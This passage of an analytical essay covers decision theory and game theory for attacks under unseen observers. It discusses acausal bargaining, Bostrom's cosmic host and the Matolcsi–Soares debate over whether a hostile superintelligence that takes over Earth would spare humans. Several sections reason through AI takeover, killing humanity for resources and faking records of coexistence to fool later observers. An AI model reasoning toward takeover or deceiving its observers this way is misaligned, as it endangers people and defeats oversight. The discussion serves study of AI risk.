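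They add that the Hobbesian trap disappears if both sides assume that the other is unlikely to attack. The neighbour would have some reason to assume this, since it too would have found a civilisation nearby and could draw the same inference. But neither side could check that the other had drawn it.

### Deciding with an incomplete list

Korhonen, Yu, and Jebari and Asker consider unseen civilisations, but they guess at what those civilisations would do. Dam asks how far an agent can trust a decision that ignores unseen civilisations. The question applies wherever agents can harm each other without knowing who else is there, and Dam mentions open networks of autonomous agents as another example. Ten of the sixteen treatments in Dam's review assume a known set of players. These ten include the models of Powell, Krainin, Konrad, and Che and colleagues from earlier sections. Dam did not choose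 the sixteen systematically, so the count doesn't describe the literature as a whole.

In Dam's model, one agent, here called the decider, has located a neighbour. It can strike the neighbour at every step, collaborate with it or do neither. The decider wants only to survive as long as possible, measured by the average number of steps that begin while it still exists. Agents it has not observed may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour, and their behaviour may depend on what the decider does.

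The main example is the most favourable to striking. The decider knows that its neighbour will attack it at every step after the first. Each attack destroys the decider with probability 0.99, while each of its own strikes destroys the neighbour with probability 0.9. It survives a step without an attack with probability 0.9. If there are two steps after the first and no unseen agent acts, the decider can expect:

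- by doing neither, 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1.91 steps
- by striking, 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 2.63 steps

Striking is therefore better by 0.72 steps. The last term in the second line is much larger because the first strike will probably destroy the neighbour before it can attack.

Now suppose unseen agents are about to destroy the neighbour anyway, so the strike is unnecessary. If the decider strikes, they attack it almost at once, and it survives for 1.9 steps on average. If it holds back, they help it, and it is almost certain to survive the next step, which gives it 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 steps. Striking is now worse by 0.9 steps. If this happens with probability w, and otherwise no unseen agent acts, striking is better on average only while

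0.72 × (1 − w) > 0.9 × w

which means that w must be below 0.445. Dam proves that no other behaviour by unseen agents could lower this threshold. Striking therefore remains the better choice under every belief that puts the chance of an unseen agent acting at 0.445 or less.

The threshold falls as the decider looks further ahead:

| Steps after the first | Lead of striking if no unseen agent acts | Most that striking can lose if one does | Threshold | Threshold if unseen agents never help |
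|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The possibility of help explains almost all of the fall. On its own, the decider has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed at every step, so it would survive no more than ten steps on average, even if nobody attacked it. Destroying the neighbour can protect only those few steps. A powerful helper could keep the decider alive for nearly all 200 steps, but the decider might lose that help if it strikes. The last column changes little because, without help, the decider would not survive long whether or not it struck.

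Above the threshold of 0.039, some beliefs favour holding back and others favour striking, so the decider also needs some idea of how observers would respond. If it thinks there is an even chance that an unseen agent will attack it, but is sure that nothing it does would affect this, striking is still the better choice. A 4 per cent chance of being watched is therefore not enough on its own to rule out a strike.

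The thresholds assume that an unseen agent might be close enough to respond by the next step. If the decider could be sure that no response would arrive before the third of the six steps after the first, the threshold would rise from 0.398 to 0.525. If none could arrive before the fifth, it would be 0.768. But in this model an agent can never be certain that it has found every agent nearby.

Arguments for peace face the same difficulty. If the neighbour would return the decider's collaboration, collaborating is better than neither collaborating nor attacking, whatever the decider believes, only if the chance of an unseen agent acting over sixty later steps is at most 0.459. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for any course of action, however well the decider knows its neighbour, unless the decider knows that every alternative would lead to its own destruction.

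These thresholds assume a rather strange worst case, in which the unseen agents protect a decider that does nothing about an aggressor and attack one that defends itself. A decider with good evidence against such behaviour could strike with confidence at probabilities above these thresholds. Dam assumes that some agents may want to help others but doesn't model why. Korhonen's reasons for expecting witnesses to oppose an unprovoked attacker also don't apply well here, because the neighbour is the aggressor.

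### How a strike can turn an attacker away

Another of Dam's examples shows that unseen agents can make a strike worthwhile even if they never help anyone. This time the neighbour is harmless, but two hostile agents that the decider has not seen are also nearby. The strong one has already found the decider and can attack once, with a 0.99 probability of success. The weak one has not found the decider, and its attack would have only a 0.1 probability of success.

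If the decider leaves its neighbour alone, the strong agent values an attack on the decider at 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, where 0.9 is the chance that the decider is still there when the attack arrives. Attacking someone else is worth only 0.847 to it, so it attacks the decider. On average, the decider survives for 1.97 of the seven steps in the example.

If the decider strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to the weak agent, which attacks before the strong agent does. The weak agent's attack will probably fail, but it makes the decider slightly less likely to be there when the strong agent's attack arrives. This lowers the value of the strong agent's attack to about 0.803, less than the 0.847 available from another target, so the strong agent chooses that target instead. The decider now survives for 4.87 steps on average. Dam calls this *displacement*. The strike hasn't deterred the strong agent,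 because the strong agent has nothing to fear from the decider.

The example works only if the strong agent's other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891. If that target is worth less, both hostile agents attack the decider after it strikes. If it is worth more, the strong agent would have gone elsewhere anyway, and striking reduces the decider's expected survival from about 5.2 steps to 4.9 because it attracts the weak agent. The decider has seen neither agent, so it can't know which case applies. Displacement is therefore a poor reason to attack a harmless neighbour, even for a civilisation that cares only about its own survival.

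Restraint has no general advantage in the model either. If unseen agents attack anyone who strikes the neighbour or collaborates with it, doing neither is best. If the neighbour returns collaboration and answers a strike with attacks, collaboration can be best. If the neighbour is an aggressor and nobody else acts, striking is best. Dam says the results "recommend no course", because anyone who argues for striking or restraint from facts about the neighbour alone is also assuming that unseen agents are unlikely to act.

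## Observers known only by reasoning

The unseen agents in Dam's model might be close enough to attack or help within a few steps. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly built superintelligence holds back because of an observer for which it has no evidence. It has never detected another superintelligence, but it infers that an older one probably exists, builds a model of it, and bargains with the model.

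### A bargain with an imagined elder

Within milliseconds of waking, the new superintelligence works out that in a universe billions of years old, it is very unlikely to be the first of its kind. A superintelligence only a few days older would have an overwhelming lead and would probably destroy it as a potential rival. The newcomer could not win a war against it, but in time could build weapons terrible enough to win some concessions. Instead of waiting, it simulates the older one so that it can negotiate at once.

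The simulated elder, called Older Brother, replies that it is afraid too. When it first woke, it also thought that it was probably not the oldest. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A new superintelligence cannot tell whether it is the oldest, and probably isn't.
2. An older one could easily destroy it and might want to.
3. Every superintelligence starts out in the same doubt, including the one that really is the oldest.
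4. While in doubt, each would like the stronger party in any meeting to spare the weaker one.
5. Each can work out that the others reason in the same way, so all of them can adopt this rule without communicating.
6. An agent that adopts the rule keeps to it even after learning that it is the stronger party.
7. A superintelligence that doesn't exist yet needs protection too, so the rule also covers any civilisation that might one day build one.

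This bargaining is *acausal*, meaning that neither party does anything that affects the other. The newcomer has to compromise with any weaker superintelligence it meets. The two can adopt an average of their goals (a "values handshake" in the story), or the weaker one can keep its own star system. If a civilisation has no superintelligence, the newcomer has to send it no signals or probes and hide its own engineering works, so that the civilisation develops as if it were alone. This is the story's answer to the Fermi paradox. The bargain therefore requires a dominant agent to let possible rivals rise.

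Not every agent would want this bargain. Suppose two superintelligences are equally likely to be the stronger, and the prize is worth 1. Each gets 0.5 on average if the stronger takes everything, and exactly 0.5 if they agree to split the prize equally. As a reader of the story points out, an agent that values resources in proportion to their amount gains nothing from the agreement. The agreement does benefit an agent that cares less about each additional unit. If its satisfaction is the square root of its share, half the prize is worth 0.71 to it, compared with 0.5 for an even chance at the whole prize.

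Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks human values are of the second sort, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A greedier agent could still gain from compromise if war would destroy part of the prize, or if the two parties' goals overlap. With overlapping goals, for example, pursuing the average of both might give each party 70 per cent of what it wants.

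### Keeping the bargain after winning

The sixth step is the difficult one, because a superintelligence that turns out to be stronger no longer needs mercy from the weaker one. Backward induction implies that it would break the bargain. Older Brother answers a similar objection by mentioning a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he expects the man to pay him on arrival. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying. But a driver who can predict that the man won't pay will leave him in the desert, so a man disposed to pay does better.

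Whether the man should pay depends on the theory of rational choice he follows:

- *Causal decision theory*: choose the act with the best expected results, holding fixed everything outside your control.
- *Evidential decision theory*: choose the act that would lead you to expect the best results if you learned that you had chosen it.
- *Functional decision theory*: choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone uses it, including in other agents' predictions of you.

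Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, distinguish causal from evidential decision theory in much this way.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of utility by sparing a weak rival and would gain 100 if some stronger agent spared it. If nobody will ever learn what it did, an agent that follows causal decision theory destroys the rival, because sparing the rival can't affect what the stronger agent does. One that follows evidential decision theory also considers what its choice suggests about others who reason as it does. Suppose it estimates a 0.52 chance that a stronger agent would spare it if it spares its own rival, and a 0.50 chance if it doesn't. Sparing the rival is then better by 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. As with Myerson's threats between states, only the difference between the two probabilities matters. An agent that follows functional decision theory may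 also spare the rival if it thinks some stronger agents use the same decision procedure.

It is unclear how an agent could predict a mind it has never met. If the newcomer simulates the elder, the simulated elder has to simulate the newcomer, and so on forever. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that agents could avoid this by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, the AI researcher Nate Soares distinguishes an agent from its decision algorithm, and notes that a predictor unable to predict an agent's passing thoughts might still predict its answer to a simple question. The choice of whether to spare the weak may be simple enough to predict, but the prediction helps only if the two agents decide in similar ways.

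DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that acausal reasoning doesn't necessarily help an agent acquire resources, so there is no reason to assume that the most powerful agents use it. An agent may also keep its commitments when others can see them but not when nobody can. According to the essay *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent using that theory also has to work out how other mathematical facts would differ if its own algorithm gave a different output, and this question may have no answer.

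In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a threat protects civilisations that haven't yet built a superintelligence. Older Brother says that, if it exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared Older Brother's makers. One reader replies that an agent that already exists need not fear that someone might have destroyed its makers first. It could make peace with existing superintelligences and conquer every civilisation that has yet to build one, like established firms that collude to keep out competitors. Another reader adds that no sane superintelligence would let a newcomer keep expanding if it was known to have made such a threat. So the story's argument is weakest before a rising rival has any power to bargain with, which is when the rival most needs protection.

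### Later civilisations, simulators and the cosmic host

Observers could deter an attacker that follows causal decision theory only if it had some chance of actually meeting them. If humanity has appeared early in the universe's history, other expanding civilisations may arise later and meet whatever spreads from Earth, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. A superintelligence that had overpowered humanity might keep people alive as evidence that it can live with weaker neighbours. Killing them would also be irreversible, while it could later change its mind about sparing them. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) made a similar appeal directly to a future unfriendly AI, arguing that exterminating humanity would not be in its interest.

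The observer might also be a *simulator*, a being that runs the attacker's whole world on a computer. A simulator could see everything the attacker did and respond at any time, so distance would not protect the attacker as it might from witnesses in space.

Bostrom combines these possibilities in what he calls the *cosmic host*, the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because the world may be a simulation, the universe may be infinite, and some physical theories imply many universes. He is much less confident that there are aliens within the observable universe, which he calls "arguably not even likely". Many members of the host might therefore never be able to reach Earth.

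Bostrom argues that they could still have influence if agents here care about what happens in places the host controls. The host could make its behaviour there depend on its model of how those agents behave here. The host's members might also come to share norms because advanced civilisations converge on similar values, or because the members deal with each other directly or model each other's choices.

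Bostrom concludes that humans have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms and to build AI that does too. But he doesn't claim to know what the norms are. They might give every civilisation an equal say, or they might give powerful ones a larger say, in which case a weak rival could have little protection. He also notes that some prudential reasons for compliance depend on uncertainty, which a civilisation might lose as it learns more. An attacker that holds back only because it can't tell who is watching may then strike.

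### How likely the observer has to be

Let s be the cost of sparing a rival, as a share of everything the attacker could otherwise have. Let q be the probability that an observer exists and would punish elimination, and L the share the attacker would then lose. If fighting costs nothing, sparing the rival is better when

q × L > s

This is the basic strike condition with s as the gain from striking. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) estimates that postponing expansion into space by a year would reduce the resources an AI could reach by at most one part in a hundred million. The delay in the first two rows below comes from this estimate, and the other figures are invented.

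| What sparing the rival costs | Share lost if punished | Probability of a punishing observer above which sparing is better |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay in expanding | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| A year's delay in expanding | Everything | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% of all resources | 10% | 10% |
| A 30% chance that the rival later takes everything | Everything | 30% |
| A 30% chance that the rival later takes everything | 50% | 60% |

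A remote possibility of being observed is enough to protect a harmless victim if the attacker takes very small probabilities seriously. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* relies on this. It proposes that simulators reward strong agents that treat weak ones kindly, and argues that a superintelligence that can't rule out such a test should use a billionth of the universe to be kind to humans.

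But an attacker also can't rule out an observer that applies the opposite test and rewards ruthlessness, perhaps because it wants a strong ally or is selecting for efficiency. If such an observer exists with probability r and would give as much as the punishing observer would take away, sparing the rival is better only when (q − r) × L > s. In the first row, q then has to exceed r by more than one in ten million, and nobody can estimate either probability that finely. The argument therefore works only if there is a positive reason to think that observers who dislike elimination are more common than those who reward it.

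Matolcsi gives a reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. The beings most interested in simulating Earth just before it builds superintelligence may be the descendants of a civilisation like humanity, and many of them would want humans to survive. Soares, whom Matolcsi quotes, sees "no particular reason" to expect such a reward. Matolcsi's reason is plausible, but it supports restraint towards humans more than towards weak rivals in general.

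### What an observer could see and would care about

An observer that arrives millions of years later has to judge what happened from what the attacker left behind. The attacker could kill its rival and fabricate records of a happy coexistence, or keep a few survivors in misery and make them look content. If faking is easy, observers will ignore the evidence, and the attacker will have no reason to produce honest evidence. An attacker that spared its rival could invite inspection and keep records that are hard to forge, but this only partly solves the problem. A simulator would not be fooled, so the problem applies mainly to later civilisations.

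Observers may also learn little from honest evidence. Sparing a harmless neighbour is attractive because it requires almost no sacrifice, but an aggressive agent can do it just as easily, as with the promises in Patell and Guest's model, which require none. To show that it is safe to live with, an attacker would probably have to do much more for its rival than let it survive.

The observer may not care about the victim. Governments sometimes protest about how other countries treat whales or livestock, but these concerns rarely decide their relations with those countries. A powerful civilisation might regard humans in the same way when dealing with the superintelligence that replaced them. Even an observer that does care might settle for something short of the victim's survival. In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares thinks aliens are more likely to buy stored copies of human minds than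 to pay for humans to survive. An attacker that expects this can destroy its victims and keep the copies.

### Paying for mercy

Soares has argued more generally that decision theory gives humans no reason to expect mercy from a hostile superintelligence. An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, so somebody has to reward restraint, and the reward has to depend on what the agent does.

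Matolcsi accepts this and proposes a payment. If humanity succeeds in building AI that shares its values, it should later run many simulations of societies on the verge of building superintelligence. When a hostile AI takes over in one of them and leaves the people alive, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that kills them gets at most a computer to run on. A hostile AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell which situation it is in. By sparing humans it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't, so sparing them is better when

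10p > 1 − p

where p is the probability that it is in such a simulation. This is true once p is above about 9 per cent. Matolcsi presents the planets as a reward because he thinks threatening the AI would be wrong, and because Soares may be right that a smart AI would ignore threats.

Soares replies that the survivors may be too rare to provide enough resources to save the others. If humanity's success depended on 75 coin tosses all going the right way, the worlds where it succeeded could not offer even one star for each world where it failed, even if they gave up everything. Matolcsi doubts the odds are so bad, and would also count civilisations that resembled humanity 200 years ago. Soares answers that counting more distant relatives adds survivors who can contribute, but also many more doomed populations to rescue.

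Another commenter, Wei Dai, objects that nothing people do today could bind their successors, who will already be safe and may prefer to keep the planets. This is the commitment problem again, here for a promise from a future humanity to an AI it has never met. If the AI thinks the simulators would keep the promise only half the time, it needs p to be above about 17 per cent. Matolcsi expects to keep his own word, since the planets would be a small share of what a successful humanity would own.

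Lucius Bushnaq, also in the comments, points out that a hostile AI that had won could run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. If hostile AIs usually win, he adds, they could run more of these simulations than humans could. Matolcsi replies that the reward would take the most resources, and that humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not offer more than humans would.

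### A rival that is still dangerous

All these arguments are easier to accept if the victim is harmless. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a hostile AI would find it easier to take humans apart for materials than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a competing superintelligence. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. A commenter replies that he should say how much an AI would gain by killing people, and estimates that the chance of a takeover killing billions is closer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent.

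Matolcsi's proposal partly avoids the problem because it lets the AI stop humans from building any rival, as long as it otherwise leaves them free. The story's bargain is more demanding because the AI would have to leave alone a civilisation that might produce its equal. Disarming a rival is easy for an agent with an overwhelming lead, but much harder when the lead is narrow and the rival can hide what it is building. An attacker in that position may think its chance of losing everything is higher than 30 per cent. It would then hold back only if it thought that an observer it knew only by reasoning was very likely to exist.
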